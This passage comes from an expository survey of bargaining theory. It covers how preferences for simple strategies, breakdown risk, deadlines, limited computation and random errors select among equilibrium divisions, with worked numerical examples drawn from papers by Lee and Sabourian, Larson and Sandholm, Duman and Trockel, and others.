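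Chatterjee and Sabourian eliminate the empty threats by adding small errors. If A may offer C 79 dollars by mistake, refusing 79 dollars will sometimes cost C money, so C's strategy has to be good in that position too. The only division left is that of the unique stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium, with shares in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². At δ = 0.9, A proposes first and gets 1/(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.369 of the pie, B gets 0.332 and C gets 0.299. If the offer were refused, B would propose next and get 0.369, worth 0.332 today, and C would get 0.332, worth 0.299 today. As δ approaches 1, each share approaches a third.

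| What the theorist requires of three players (δ = 0.9) | Divisions that remain |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | All, with any delay |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | All |
| Equilibrium with complexity costs | All, agreed by period 3 |
| Equilibrium with complexity costs and small errors | 0.369, 0.332, 0.299 |

Without the preference for simplicity, requiring threats to be credible does not rule out the reward scheme, because the scheme is already subgame-perfect. The errors also have to be rare. If players often made greedy offers by mistake, the reward states would be used often enough to justify the complexity they add.

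This is a better defence of stationary strategies than simply assuming them. But the other players must still expect A's stationary offer however often A has demanded too much, now because A's automaton has no state for doing anything else. That is convincing only if everyone remains sure that A shares the preference for simplicity, even after A has repeatedly done something that such an automaton would not do.

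### How simplicity ends a stalemate

The two-player alternating-offers game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, so a preference for simpler strategies can do little to narrow the set. Lee and Sabourian therefore study a two-player game with many equilibria, the negotiation game of Lutz-Alexander Busch and Quan Wen. The players bargain over a surplus that arrives in every period, and an agreement fixes their shares permanently. After each refusal they play a "disagreement game", which determines what they earn in that period. In the standard example, a union whose contract has run out decides, each time wage talks fail, whether to strike or keep working at the old wage until the next offer.

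Suppose the surplus is 1 per period and, after a refusal, each side can either cooperate or obstruct. If both cooperate, each earns 0.4. If only one obstructs, the obstructor earns 0.5 and the other loses 0.1. If both obstruct, both earn nothing. Without an agreement, the players together earn at most 0.8, so every period of disagreement wastes at least 0.2.

Busch and Wen proved a kind of folk theorem for this game. With the numbers above, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 0.3. They could, for instance, cooperate forever without signing an agreement and earn 0.4 each. If player 1 offered player 2 half the surplus, player 2 would refuse, because both would expect the refusal to lead to an agreement that gave player 2 nearly 0.7.

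A preference for simplicity rules out that expectation. The favourable agreement never happens if neither player deviates, so neither automaton keeps a state for it. After a refusal, the worst that can happen to player 1 is one unusual period of the disagreement game, followed by a return to some point on the usual path, where both earn 0.4. At δ = 0.9, player 2 can therefore get at most 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41 on average by refusing, and must accept an offer of 0.42. Player 1 ends the stalemate by making that offer, since it leaves player 1 with 0.58 instead of 0.4.

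Lee and Sabourian prove that this works in general when players are patient enough that one period of disagreement matters little. If the disagreement game has no efficient outcome, as here, the players agree within two periods, their strategies are stationary and they waste almost nothing. In the example, the preference for simplicity also determines the division. After each refusal, stationary players must play an equilibrium of the disagreement game, and in the only one, both obstruct and earn nothing. The game then reduces to ordinary alternating offers, in which the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. If the disagreement game had several equilibria, the division could depend on which one the players expected after a refusal, but every such division would be nearly efficient.

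The lexicographic preference guarantees less when the disagreement game has an efficient outcome. Patient players may then disagree forever, as long as they waste almost nothing from some period on. The theorem does not rule out waste before that period. With any positive complexity cost c, sufficiently patient players waste almost nothing from the start.

Neither bargaining nor a preference for simplicity is enough by itself to produce this result. In Busch and Wen's model, players can bargain in every period, yet a large range of equilibria remains. Lee and Sabourian cite examples of repeated games without bargaining in which a preference for simplicity rules out no payoffs except those that some player would refuse anyway.

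### What a small fee changes

Lee and Sabourian apply the same preference to a game by Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli. Two players take turns making offers on how to divide a pie. At the start of each period, each player decides whether to pay a fee, and they bargain in that period only if both pay. Suppose the pie is 100 dollars, the fee is one dollar per player, and δ = 0.9.

Without the preference for simplicity, this game has subgame-perfect equilibria in which player 1 gets any amount from 11.80 to 99 dollars, either at once or after a delay of any length. Player 2 can hold out for as much as 88.20 because both players expect player 2 to refuse a lower offer and receive 99 dollars in the next period. After the fee that leaves 98, which is worth 88.20 today. In another equilibrium, nobody ever pays the fee.

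With the preference for simplicity, only this last equilibrium remains, however small the fee. The proof has three steps.

1. If the players reach an agreement at all, they reach it in the first period. Suppose they would agree later. The responder to the final offer has nothing to look forward to after a refusal except a repeat of the same path, which would bring the same share later and at the price of another fee. The proposer could therefore offer slightly less, and the responder would still accept.
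2. An agreement in the first period uses only one state per role, so the players' strategies are stationary.
3. Stationary players do not pay. Suppose player 2, as responder, expects next period's talks to be worth v dollars after the fee. Once both have paid today's fee, player 1 has no reason to offer more than 0.9v. Player 2 would end up with 0.9v − 1 by paying and 0.9v by staying away, and so stays away.

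Economists call the problem in the third step hold-up. Player 2 has to spend money before the offer comes, and by then it is too late to ask for it back. In the other equilibria player 2 does get it back, because a stingy offer would shift everyone's expectations in player 2's favour. That shift requires states that the players use only after a stingy offer, and players who prefer simplicity drop those states, just as they did in the negotiation game. Dropping the unused states ruled out a wasteful stalemate in that game, but here it rules out the only arrangement that made it worthwhile to turn up.

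A fee has the same effect in the negotiation game. If the players in the earlier example have to pay to make or hear an offer, they never bargain, and they earn at most 0.8 between them instead of the 1 they could have had in every period. This is true even if the fee is only a cent and the surplus lasts forever. Lee and Sabourian conclude that the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely will exhaust their mutual gains, holds for such players if and only if bargaining costs nothing.

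That conclusion is slightly stronger than their theorems. If the disagreement game has more than one equilibrium, the players can reward a responder for refusing a low offer by playing a better equilibrium in the same period, which requires no memory of earlier periods. An agreement may then survive if the fee is no larger than b, the most any player could gain from switching between two equilibria of the disagreement game. To rule this out, Lee and Sabourian give the automaton separate states for bargaining and for the disagreement game, so it needs an extra state to react to the offer. The timing of the fee also matters in the negotiation game. If both players decide simultaneously whether to pay, the result requires a positive c and patient players, because under the lexicographic preference they could wait for an agreed date and both pay then.

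Lee and Sabourian present the result as an explanation of why fully informed people fail to agree. Taken literally, it implies that people will never attend a negotiation if doing so costs them even a bus fare. In practice, people do attend, and they often reach agreement. They may keep some threats in reserve that they never use, or they may recover the fare in ways that the game leaves out. In either case, it would be rash to use a preference for simplicity as a general method of choosing among equilibria.

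### Simplicity measured in other ways

Economists have reached quite different conclusions by changing what counts as simple and which players have to be simple. Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games*, replace the calculating player with a population in which successful strategies spread. They call a strategy stable if no rival can displace it, and a rival that earns the same payoff can displace it by being simpler. Their notion of complexity is weaker than counting an automaton's states. As Lee and Sabourian describe it, one automaton is simpler than another if merging some of the other's states into one would produce it.

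When everyone in the population uses a stable strategy, two players agree immediately, and neither would wait one period to swap shares. If player 1 gets x, then x ≥ δ(1 − x) and 1 − x ≥ δx, so x lies between δ/(1 + δ) and 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the range is 0.474 to 0.526, and it narrows to an even split as δ approaches 1. The result still holds, and matters most, when there is a smallest unit of money. If players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ = 0.995, every division is subgame-perfect, but only 50 cents each meets both conditions.

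Simplicity also selects a standard outcome in markets where buyers and sellers meet and bargain. Lee and Sabourian mention that Sabourian, alone and with Douglas Gale, studied such markets using a measure like the one in the multiperson game. The measure supports the competitive outcome, in which trade takes place at the price that balances supply and demand.

Okbay limits players' memory instead of assuming that they prefer to use less of it. In her version of the game with three or more players, a strategy can depend only on the current period and the one before. She argues that the stationary division is then the only subgame-perfect one, because players cannot tell who deviated. If B refuses a greedy offer from A, the next round's players remember the offer but not the round before it, so they cannot tell whether A was supposed to make it and cannot reliably reward B for refusing.

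Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski, in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, reach the opposite conclusion for a general class of such games. They show that sufficiently patient players who remember only one period can sustain any possible agreement, with immediate acceptance. Their article is peer-reviewed, whereas Okbay's result comes from a master's thesis, and her proof appears to have a gap. She assumes that refusing a given offer leads to the same future whatever came before. But once B has refused, C's vote no longer affects the outcome of the round, so C can use it to record what happened one round earlier. A short memory is not much of a limit if players can record the past in their moves, and Okbay herself observes that a proposer could encode the entire history in the distant decimal places of an offer.

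Spiegler (2004) applies simplicity to what a player believes about the opponent in *Simplicity of beliefs and delay tactics in a concession game*. He imagines negotiators who must justify themselves afterwards to their own side, which has seen every move but does not know the opponent's strategy. Their side accepts only the simplest explanation that fits the opponent's moves. In a simple Nash equilibrium, the players' strategies are best replies to each other, and no automaton with fewer states than a player's strategy could have produced that player's moves.

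In Spiegler's game, two players take turns to concede a point or refuse, and the game ends when their concessions reach a fixed total. Each player wants to make as few concessions as possible but does not mind how long the talks last. Suppose the total is two. Player 1 refuses twice, concedes in period 5 and then refuses twice more, while player 2 refuses four times and concedes in period 10. Player 1 would like to say that player 2 would never have conceded if player 1 had not conceded first. An automaton that behaves this way for player 2 needs four states: one for waiting until player 1 concedes, two for the refusals that follow and one for conceding.

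Three states are enough to explain the same moves. In this account, player 2 refuses twice and concedes on the third turn, but restarts the count whenever player 1 concedes. If player 1 had refused in period 5, player 2 would have conceded in period 6, so player 1's concession now looks like a mistake.

To make the concession look necessary, player 1 must hold out longer before making it than player 2 does afterwards. But player 2 must also justify a concession, which requires holding out longer than player 1. They cannot both do so, and Spiegler proves that no simple Nash equilibrium has each player conceding once. He extends this result to longer games under further restrictions on the automata. Outcomes in which one player makes every concession survive, because "always concede" and "always refuse" are best replies to each other and need only one state each. Simplicity of beliefs therefore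 rules out the compromises but does not determine which player concedes.

Spiegler compares this with the usual preference for simple strategies. A player who wants a small automaton has a reason to concede early, because waiting uses up states, whereas a player who needs a simple account of the opponent has a reason to wait. He does not claim to have explained delay in real negotiations, since his theorems show only that compromises are unstable, not that players will stall.

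### The cost of finding a simple strategy

The number of states measures how hard a strategy is to carry out. Okbay, following Rubinstein, lists the usual reasons for wanting fewer states: a small automaton is less likely to break down, is easier to learn and takes less effort to run. None of these reasons concerns the effort of finding out that the strategy is a good one. A player in the machine game compares all possible automata, including infinite ones in Lee and Sabourian's version, and picks the smallest of the best replies. A player capable of that comparison would have little need to save a few states.

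The objection would matter less if strategies that are easy to run were also easy to find. Some are, such as never paying the fee, but the stationary division among three players is not easy to find. To offer 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, A has to work out what B and C would get by refusing, which depends on what they would offer in turn. An automaton that always offers equal thirds has the same number of states but takes no calculation to find. The number of states also doesn't measure how complicated each state is. For example, a single state could hold a rule that accepts only offers with a prime number of cents.

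The selection could also fail if finding strategies takes effort. Nearly all of these results depend on players noticing that they never use some state and removing it. To be sure that a threat will never be used, a player has to know the other side's automaton and trace the whole course of play. A player who wants to avoid that effort may sensibly keep the threat. The reward states then remain, and so do the full range of divisions among three players and the agreements that survive a fee.

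Evolution avoids the problem because nobody has to search for the best automaton when members of a population copy successful strategies. But when two strategies earn the same payoff, only their difference in complexity can favour one of them. If the penalty for keeping an idle state is tiny, the simpler strategy will spread very slowly, and errors that occasionally make the state useful could easily outweigh the advantage of simplicity.

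## Stopping the talks or the calculation early

A preference for simple strategies selects a division only if the players can find the simplest best reply, which takes time. The talks may end first because a party walks out, a rival buyer turns up or a court date arrives. The risk of this gives both players a reason to settle, and with two players it can determine the division. Alternatively, the talks may continue while a bargainer has to stop calculating and act on the best answer so far, which may depend on where the calculation started.

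### A risk that the talks break down

In the best-known version of alternating offers, players settle because delay makes every share worth less. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this with a game in which players settle because the talks might collapse. Suppose delay doesn't reduce the value of a share, but after every refusal the talks end with probability p, leaving both players at the disagreement point. Otherwise the player who refused makes the next offer.

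In the earlier 100-dollar example, player 1's utility is the number of dollars they receive, player 2's is the square root of the number they receive, and neither gets anything if the talks collapse. Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept.

1. Player 1 can take y now, or refuse and get x with probability 1 − p. Player 2 therefore offers y = (1 − p)x.
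2. Player 2 can take 100 − x now, or refuse and get 100 − y with probability 1 − p. Player 1 therefore chooses x so that √(100 − x) = (1 − p)√(100 − y).

A discount factor of 1 − p would give the same two conditions, so player 1 again gets 70.1 dollars as proposer when p = 0.1 and 67.0 when p = 0.01. As responder, player 1 gets 63.1 and 66.3 dollars respectively. Both shares approach the 66.7 dollars of Nash's solution as p approaches zero.

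The two conditions also explain why the limit is Nash's solution in general. Player 1's utility at y is 1 − p times its utility at x, and player 2's utility at x is 1 − p times its utility at y. The product of the two utilities is therefore the same at x and y (383 when p = 0.1). Since the product rises to a single peak, which is Nash's solution, and then falls, the peak lies between x and y, and both approach it as p shrinks.

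The figures match those for discounting, but neither player in this game minds waiting. Player 2 gets less because refusing an offer is a gamble, and player 2 dislikes gambles more than player 1 does. This is the explanation Nash had in mind.

The effect of a player's outside option depends on whether chance or choice ends the talks. Suppose two players are dividing 100 dollars, both care only about expected dollars, and player 2 would collect 20 dollars from someone else if the talks collapsed. With a small risk of collapse, player 2 gets about 60 dollars, which is the 20 plus half of the other 80. Now suppose the talks never collapse, delay slightly reduces the value of a deal, and player 2 can have the 20 dollars only by walking out. Then the option doesn't improve player 2's share. As Binmore and colleagues explain in their 1989 survey, player 2 would rather keep bargaining for about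 50 than leave with 20, so player 1 can ignore the threat. An option worth 60 would raise player 2's share to exactly 60.

That result assumes that players can leave only after refusing an offer themselves. Avner Shaked studied markets in which a player can also leave after the other side refuses, as when dealers make quick binding trades by telephone. A player can then present an offer as final. The other side believes this in only some equilibria, so this option to leave makes the outcome indeterminate again.

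The more patient player gets a larger share. If the players discount at annual rates r1 and r2 and the time between offers is very short, player 1's share of a pie is r2/(r1 + r2), so a player with a rate of 5 per cent gets two-thirds against one with a rate of 10 per cent. The same algebra applies when players disagree about the risk of breakdown. Suppose player 1 puts it at 1 per cent and player 2 at 2 per cent, both care only about expected dollars, and each knows the other's estimate but keeps to their own. Player 1 then gets 67.1 dollars as proposer. The true risk does not affect the division, because each player's willingness to refuse depends only on what that player believes. If player 2 instead treated player 1's lower estimate as evidence and reduced their own, the division would move back towards equality.

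Because the risk acts like a discount factor, the known weaknesses of alternating offers return for players who care only about expected dollars. Three players can still sustain any division by rewarding whoever refuses a greedy offer, unless more than half of all refusals end the talks. If two players divide one dollar into whole cents, every division is again an equilibrium once the risk falls below 1 per cent, or below 0.01 per cent for 100 dollars. This is awkward for the argument for Nash's solution, which needs the risk to be very small.

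### Deadlines and forgetfulness

A deadline is a breakdown that is certain to happen at a fixed time. Ideal players who know the deadline work backwards from the final offer and agree at once, but real negotiators often wait. In one sample of court cases, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial. In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported that agreements also bunched just before the deadline in laboratory experiments. This pattern varied far less with the details of the bargaining problem than other features of the outcome did.

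An agent may wait because an early offer reveals information. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, consider agents who do not know each other's deadlines. Making an offer suggests that the agent's own deadline is close, so the other side does better to hold out. If the other side accepts, the agent learns that it offered too much and should have waited longer. In most cases, an agent's payoff in this model does not depend on its patience or attitude to risk. In alternating-offers bargaining, by contrast, patience affects the division when delay reduces payoffs, and attitude to risk affects it when the talks may break down at random.

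In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, Wittbrodt (2025) explains delay by a limit on memory. One player makes all the offers, up to a final period, and the other can only accept or refuse. The responder is absentminded, meaning that he remembers no earlier offers and does not know which period it is. Wittbrodt has in mind organisations such as a prosecutor's office, where different attorneys may handle the same plea negotiation at different times. In the basic version, each offer is either greedy or fair. With 100 dollars to divide, a greedy offer leaves the responder 25 and a fair one leaves him 50.

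If the responder had perfect memory, he would accept 25 in the last period, so the proposer would make the greedy offer from the start and the responder would accept it immediately. If the responder is absentminded and patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium.

- The proposer always makes the greedy offer and the responder always accepts, as before.
- The proposer always makes the fair offer, because the responder would usually refuse a greedy one. A greedy offer would surprise him, and he would take it to have come early, with a fair offer still to follow.
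- The proposer is greedy until the last period and then randomises. The responder accepts greedy offers two times in three, which makes the proposer indifferent at the deadline, since two-thirds of 75 is 50.

In the third equilibrium, with two periods and a discount factor of 0.9, the players have a 67 per cent chance of agreeing in the first period and a 27 per cent chance of agreeing in the second. In the remaining 6 per cent of cases they never agree, although both know that any agreement would be better than none. More patience makes failure slightly more likely, because the proposer must then be greedy more often at the deadline to keep the responder willing to accept earlier.

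This explains why some talks last a long time, but not why agreements cluster at the end. However distant the deadline is, two-thirds of the pairs agree in the first period and the number of new agreements falls in each period after that. The chance that a pair still bargaining will reach agreement does rise at the deadline. The equilibrium requires more patience as the number of periods grows. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two periods, 0.886 with three and 0.971 with four.

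A limit on what one player can remember can also turn one equilibrium outcome into several, because it removes the backward reasoning that made the ideal answer unique. If the proposer can offer any split, takes no account of earlier refusals and is at all impatient, she again gets everything immediately. But if neither player minds waiting, every split from 0:100 to 100:0 is an equilibrium. Agreement can then also be delayed, provided the proposer's second offer depends on her first.

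### Computing until the deadline

In all these games the players know what an agreement would be worth, but in practice they may have to calculate it first. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats this calculation as part of a player's strategy. In its example, two delivery companies must plan routes for the next day. Each could deliver its own parcels with its own vans, or the two could pool their vans and parcels and drive fewer miles. There isn't enough time to find the best routes exactly, so each company runs an anytime algorithm. The game has four steps.

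1. In each unit of time before the deadline, each company privately works on one of three problems: its own routes, the other company's routes or the joint routes.
2. As it works, it uses records of earlier runs to predict how much further computation will improve each plan.
3. At the deadline, one company offers to carry out its joint plan and pay the other a stated amount.
4. If the other company refuses, each carries out the plan it has for its own vans.

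An equilibrium must now specify what the companies compute as well as what they offer and accept. Each company determines its own disagreement point by deciding how long to work on its own routes, so the disagreement point is no longer given in the problem.

Suppose companies A and B each have two hours. A plan for a company's own vans is worth 30 dollars after one hour and does not improve in the second. A joint plan is worth 80 dollars after one hour and 100 after two. Both kinds of plan are worthless without any computation.

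If both companies know that A will make the offer, B should work on its own routes whatever A does, because B's plan determines both what B gets if it refuses and the least that A can offer. A then spends both hours on the joint plan, offers B 30 dollars and keeps 70. Larson and Sandholm prove that when both companies can predict exactly how their algorithms will perform, the proposer can spend all its time on the joint plan if that is worth more than the two separate plans together, and on its own plan otherwise. The companies therefore create as much value as they can, even though B's plan is used only for bargaining.

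If a coin toss at the deadline decides who makes the offer, the game no longer has an equilibrium in which each company follows a definite plan, as checking the possible cases shows.

- If both companies spend both hours on the joint plan, neither has anything to fall back on, so each would offer the other nothing. A company that moved one hour to its own routes would lose 20 dollars when it proposed and gain 30 when it did not.
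- If both companies divide their time, each would offer the other 30 dollars. Neither can see what the other has computed, so a company that secretly skipped its own routes would still be offered 30. It would gain 20 dollars when it proposed and lose nothing when it did not.
- If only one divides its time, the other would be offered nothing, and would gain by moving an hour to its own routes, as in the first case.

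The companies therefore have to randomise. In one equilibrium each divides its time with probability 1/2. A company that has only a joint plan offers 30 dollars, which the other always accepts. A company that has both plans offers nothing. One time in four both companies have their own plans, the offer fails, and they earn 60 dollars between them instead of the 80 they would have earned by pooling. Each earns 42.50 dollars on average, but would earn 50 if both could promise to work only on the joint plan. Every equilibrium of this game is inefficient, because the companies can be sure of the full 100 dollars only if both spend both hours on the joint plan, and in no equilibrium are they certain to do so.

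Larson and Sandholm also state that some games of this kind have no equilibrium without randomising, but their proof appears to contain a slip. The inequalities they print can all hold only if each company is indifferent between its options, and in that case an equilibrium without randomising exists. The delivery example shows that the claim is still correct.

Uncertainty about the other side's plan can prevent agreement even when both companies know who will propose. Suppose A makes the offer and its own routes are worth nothing. B's own plan will be worth either 10 or 60 dollars, with equal probability, and an hour's work reveals which. The joint plan is worth 95 dollars after one hour of work and 100 after two. If the companies have only one hour, A spends it on the joint plan. Offering B 60 would leave A with a certain 35, while offering 10 would leave A with 85 half the time, or 42.50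 on average. A therefore offers 10. Half the time B refuses and earns 60 alone, leaving the joint plan worth 95 unused.

If A has a second hour, it should spend it on B's routes. This produces no plan that A can use, but knowing B's figure lets A offer exactly enough each time, so the two always reach agreement and A is left with 60 dollars on average. Spending the hour on improving the joint plan would add only 5 dollars.

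A later paper, Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, also lets the companies bargain while they compute, taking turns to make offers after each step of computation. Except in special cases, such as when further computation has stopped improving any plan, the companies make no offers until the first deadline, because an earlier offer would reveal too much about what the proposer had found. The company whose turn it is at that deadline then makes a single offer, so whether the number of rounds is odd or even can decide which company has the advantage. A company with a later deadline than its rival does not necessarily do better.

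These models assume that companies with too little time to plan their routes still know the equilibrium of a much more complicated game. If each step of computation on each problem can turn out in two ways, Larson and Sandholm's bound for finding the proposer's best strategy grows as 8 to the power T², where T is the number of steps. For three steps, that is about 134 million. They suggest doing this calculation in advance, which is reasonable for companies that face the same kind of problem every day. They also acknowledge that revising beliefs during the talks may take more computation than a limited agent can do.

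### Machines that simulate each other

In the late 1980s Ken Binmore proposed modelling players as computing machines. A machine could predict its opponent by simulating it. But if the opponent works in the same way, the first machine must also simulate the opponent's simulation of the first machine, and so on. Neither machine produces an answer unless something stops the process, and the innermost simulation must then return an answer without further reasoning to support it.

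The default demand matters a great deal in the demand game. Suppose both machines use the same default. A machine of depth 0 makes that demand. A machine of depth 1 assumes the other will make the default demand and asks for the rest of the 100 dollars, a machine of depth 2 assumes the other has depth 1, and so on. With a default of 70, the demands at successive depths alternate between 70 and 30 for as long as the reasoning continues.

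| Depths of players 1 and 2 | Default demand 50 | Default demand 70 | Default demand 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 50, 50 | 70, 70 (no deal) | 90, 90 (no deal) |
| 2 and 3 | 50, 50 | 70, 30 | 90, 10 |
| 3 and 2 | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 10, 90 |
| 3 and 3 | 50, 50 | 30, 30 (40 unclaimed) | 10, 10 (80 unclaimed) |

The failures happen because two machines of equal depth each assume the other is one step shallower, even though each correctly calculates its best reply to that assumed opponent. An extra step of reasoning by one machine can change the outcome from no deal to agreement, and a further step by the other can leave money unclaimed. Being deeper than the opponent does not help. A machine of depth 3 predicts a machine of depth 2 perfectly, but with a default of 70 it gets 30 dollars, because the opponent cannot tell that it faces a better reasoner and so has no reason to ask for less.

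Limited depth does much less harm in alternating offers with a risk of breakdown. Suppose both players care only about expected dollars and p = 0.1. A player looks 50 rounds ahead, makes any guess at all about what the proposer would get there, and works backwards. As in alternating offers with a last round, each step back shrinks the error by a tenth, so the player's estimate of today's division of 100 dollars is wrong by at most 27 cents. The risk that the talks will stop makes it safe to stop calculating. At p = 0.01, where the division is closer to Nash's solution, the same accuracy takes about 520 rounds. (A player who notices the pattern can solve for the limit directly, but that is a different kind of reasoning from simulating one round after another.)

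### Beliefs about beliefs, to a finite depth

A bargainer may have to learn during the talks how the other side reasons. In *Resource Bounded Decision-Theoretic Bargaining with Finite Interactive Epistemologies*, Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz build bargaining programs for this situation. Each program assigns probabilities to different models of its opponent and maximises its own expected payoff. They do not use equilibrium as a guide, partly because many games have several equilibria and nothing identifies the rational choice among them.

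In the bargaining game, a seller names a series of falling prices, and the buyer accepts one or waits for the next. The item costs the seller nothing and is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows the exact value. A level-0 seller lowers the price by a simple rule, without considering the buyer. A level-0 buyer accepts any price that leaves a certain minimum profit. A level-1 program has beliefs about which level-0 opponent it faces. A level-2 program can also consider level-1 opponents, which have their own beliefs about level-0 programs.

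Even two levels can require a lot of computation. A level-2 seller has to choose a series of prices, and with prices in steps of 0.02, a complete search could take about 70 trillion computations in one of Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz's experiments. They reduce the work by storing the solution for each state of belief, so the program never solves for the same state twice. They also let the program use larger price steps, which gives a quicker but less profitable answer.

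In one example, a level-1 buyer values the item at 0.9 and has a discount factor of 0.7. The buyer assigns a probability of 0.7 to a seller who follows a particular price list and 0.3 to one who cuts the price by 0.2 each time. The real seller matches neither and asks for 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on.

The buyer refuses the first two prices, which fit both models. The next price, 0.6, is not on the list, so only the second model remains, and the buyer now expects a price of 0.4. Waiting for that is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, more than the 0.3 available now, so the buyer refuses again. At 0.4, the buyer expects 0.2 next. Waiting for that is worth 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 available now, so the buyer accepts.

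If the talks had gone one round further, the price of 0.3 would have ruled out the second model as well, leaving the buyer with no explanation for the seller's behavior. To avoid this, Varkey and Gmytrasiewicz give their programs an extra model in which the opponent acts at random. This model fits any sequence of prices, so the buyer can always continue, but it is of little use for prediction.

Reasoning to a finite depth gives the buyer a single decision at every price, but that decision depends on the rules the designer gave the level-0 sellers. If the buyer in the example had expected cuts of 0.1 throughout, waiting at 0.6 would have seemed worth only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the buyer would have paid 0.6 instead of 0.4.

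## Lotteries and random mistakes as ways to select a division

A bargainer who stops calculating has to rely on a starting guess, and two players with badly matched guesses may fail to reach a deal. They could instead agree to a lottery. Randomness can also arise unintentionally, from uncertainty about which demands are compatible or from the players' own mistakes. Several theorists have argued that even a little randomness of this kind singles out one division.

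### Agreeing to toss a coin

Two heirs both want a painting, and neither has the money to buy the other out. Without a lottery, the possible payoffs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if they never agree, (0, 0). Giving the painting to the first heir with probability p adds every point (p, 1 − p) between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The heirs' positions are symmetric, so a fair coin toss is the only solution that is both symmetric and efficient. It makes no difference if one heir wants the painting more, because their utilities have no common scale.

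The heirs can disagree about the odds once the options favour one side. Suppose they could also share the painting, which would be worth 0.4 to player 1 and 0.9 to player 2. They might then agree that player 1 gets the painting outright with probability q and that they share it otherwise. The Nash product is largest at q = 1/6, where the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.75. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives q = 1/3 and a payoff of 0.6 each. If both heirs insist on the same q, neither gains by insisting alone on another, so many different odds can be equilibria, just as many divisions can in the demand game.

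When the players can divide the good, a lottery may be inefficient. In the 100-dollar example, player 2 would accept 25 dollars for certain rather than a fair coin toss for the whole sum, and player 1 would then keep 75 dollars instead of an average of 50.

### Doubt about which demands are compatible

Nash used chance differently in the 1953 version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. He proposed to "smooth" the demand game to "escape from this troublesome non–uniqueness". Duman and Trockel (2020) quote the passage in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* and set out a formal version of the argument in four steps, with the disagreement point at (0, 0).

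1. Both players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let h be the probability that a given pair of demands succeeds. It equals 1 for every feasible pair and falls quickly towards 0 as the demands move beyond the feasible set.
2. Player 1's expected payoff is u1 × h. A larger demand raises u1 but may lower h, so player 1 stops where a further increase would reduce h by the same percentage as it raised u1. Player 2 does the same with u2 × h.
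3. Take the pair of demands that maximises u1 × u2 × h. If player 2's demand stays fixed, player 1 cannot raise u1 × h by changing demands, since that would also raise the product of all three. The same holds for player 2, so this pair is an equilibrium.
4. As the doubt shrinks, h approaches 1 inside the feasible set and 0 outside it. The pair from step 3 therefore approaches the feasible pair that maximises u1 × u2, which is Nash's solution.

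In the 100-dollar example, if h depends only on the total that the players demand, an extra dollar carries the same risk whichever player asks for it. If each player asks for 50 dollars, one more dollar raises player 1's utility by 2 per cent and player 2's by about 1 per cent, so player 1 will still want more at a level of risk that makes player 2 stop. The two percentages match only when player 1 asks for twice as much as player 2.

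Suppose demands totalling T dollars, where T is above 100, succeed with probability exp(−(T − 100)²/k). At k = 412, demands totalling 110 dollars would succeed 78 per cent of the time. The players then demand 68.7 and 34.3 dollars, and succeed 98 per cent of the time. At k = 135, the chance for a total of 110 falls to 48 per cent and the demands fall to 67.3 and 33.7 dollars. Rasmusen builds another bargaining model on the related intuition that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks fail, and so has less reason to be tough.

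The doubt has to set in gradually to rule out the other divisions. Suppose instead that the pot holds somewhere between 100 and 103 dollars, with every amount equally likely. Raising the total demanded from 100 to 101 dollars would then reduce the chance of agreement by a third. Every division of 100 dollars that gives player 1 at least 3 dollars and player 2 at least 1.50 is still an equilibrium, and nearly every division remains one however narrow the range becomes. This is consistent with Eric van Damme's theorems, which Duman and Trockel extend. In those theorems, Nash's solution is the only efficient division that is a limit of equilibria under every kind of smoothing in a broad class.

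In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called the argument ingenious and mathematically sound but failed to see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel object that it assumes the symmetry it seems to explain. They let the two players assign different chances of success to the same demands, h^(1/2α) for player 1 and h^(1/2(1−α)) for player 2. The selected division then maximises u1^α × u2^(1−α), so a theorist can select any efficient division that leaves both players with something by choosing α between 0 and 1. At α = 2/3, player 1 assigns a 71 per cent chance of success when player 2 assigns 50 per cent, and player 1 gets 80 dollars in the example.

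Duman and Trockel conclude that Nash's solution is no more stable than the others. They are right about stability, but there is still a separate reason to favor α = 1/2. Only then do both players assign the same probability to the same event, which people with the same information have a reason to do. Nash's argument therefore works for players who share an estimate of the risk, but it does not explain how they came to share it.

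### Errors in the demands themselves

Nash left the source of the doubt vague. Carlsson (1991), in *A Bargaining Model Where Parties Make Errors*, attributed it to errors in the players' own bids. A buyer and a seller each name a price, and a random error shifts each one. They trade if the buyer's shifted price is higher than the seller's, at a price between the two. Carlsson claimed that as the errors shrink, an equilibrium of this game approaches Nash's solution.

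Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, found mistakes in Carlsson's derivation. When errors have a maximum size, the formula for a player's expected payoff changes with the distance between the two bids. Carlsson used one formula throughout, and most of his analysis depends on it. His claim could still be true, but the published proof does not establish it. Ken Binmore had sketched a similar model in 1987 with errors of unlimited size, and Van Essen's criticism does not apply to that version.

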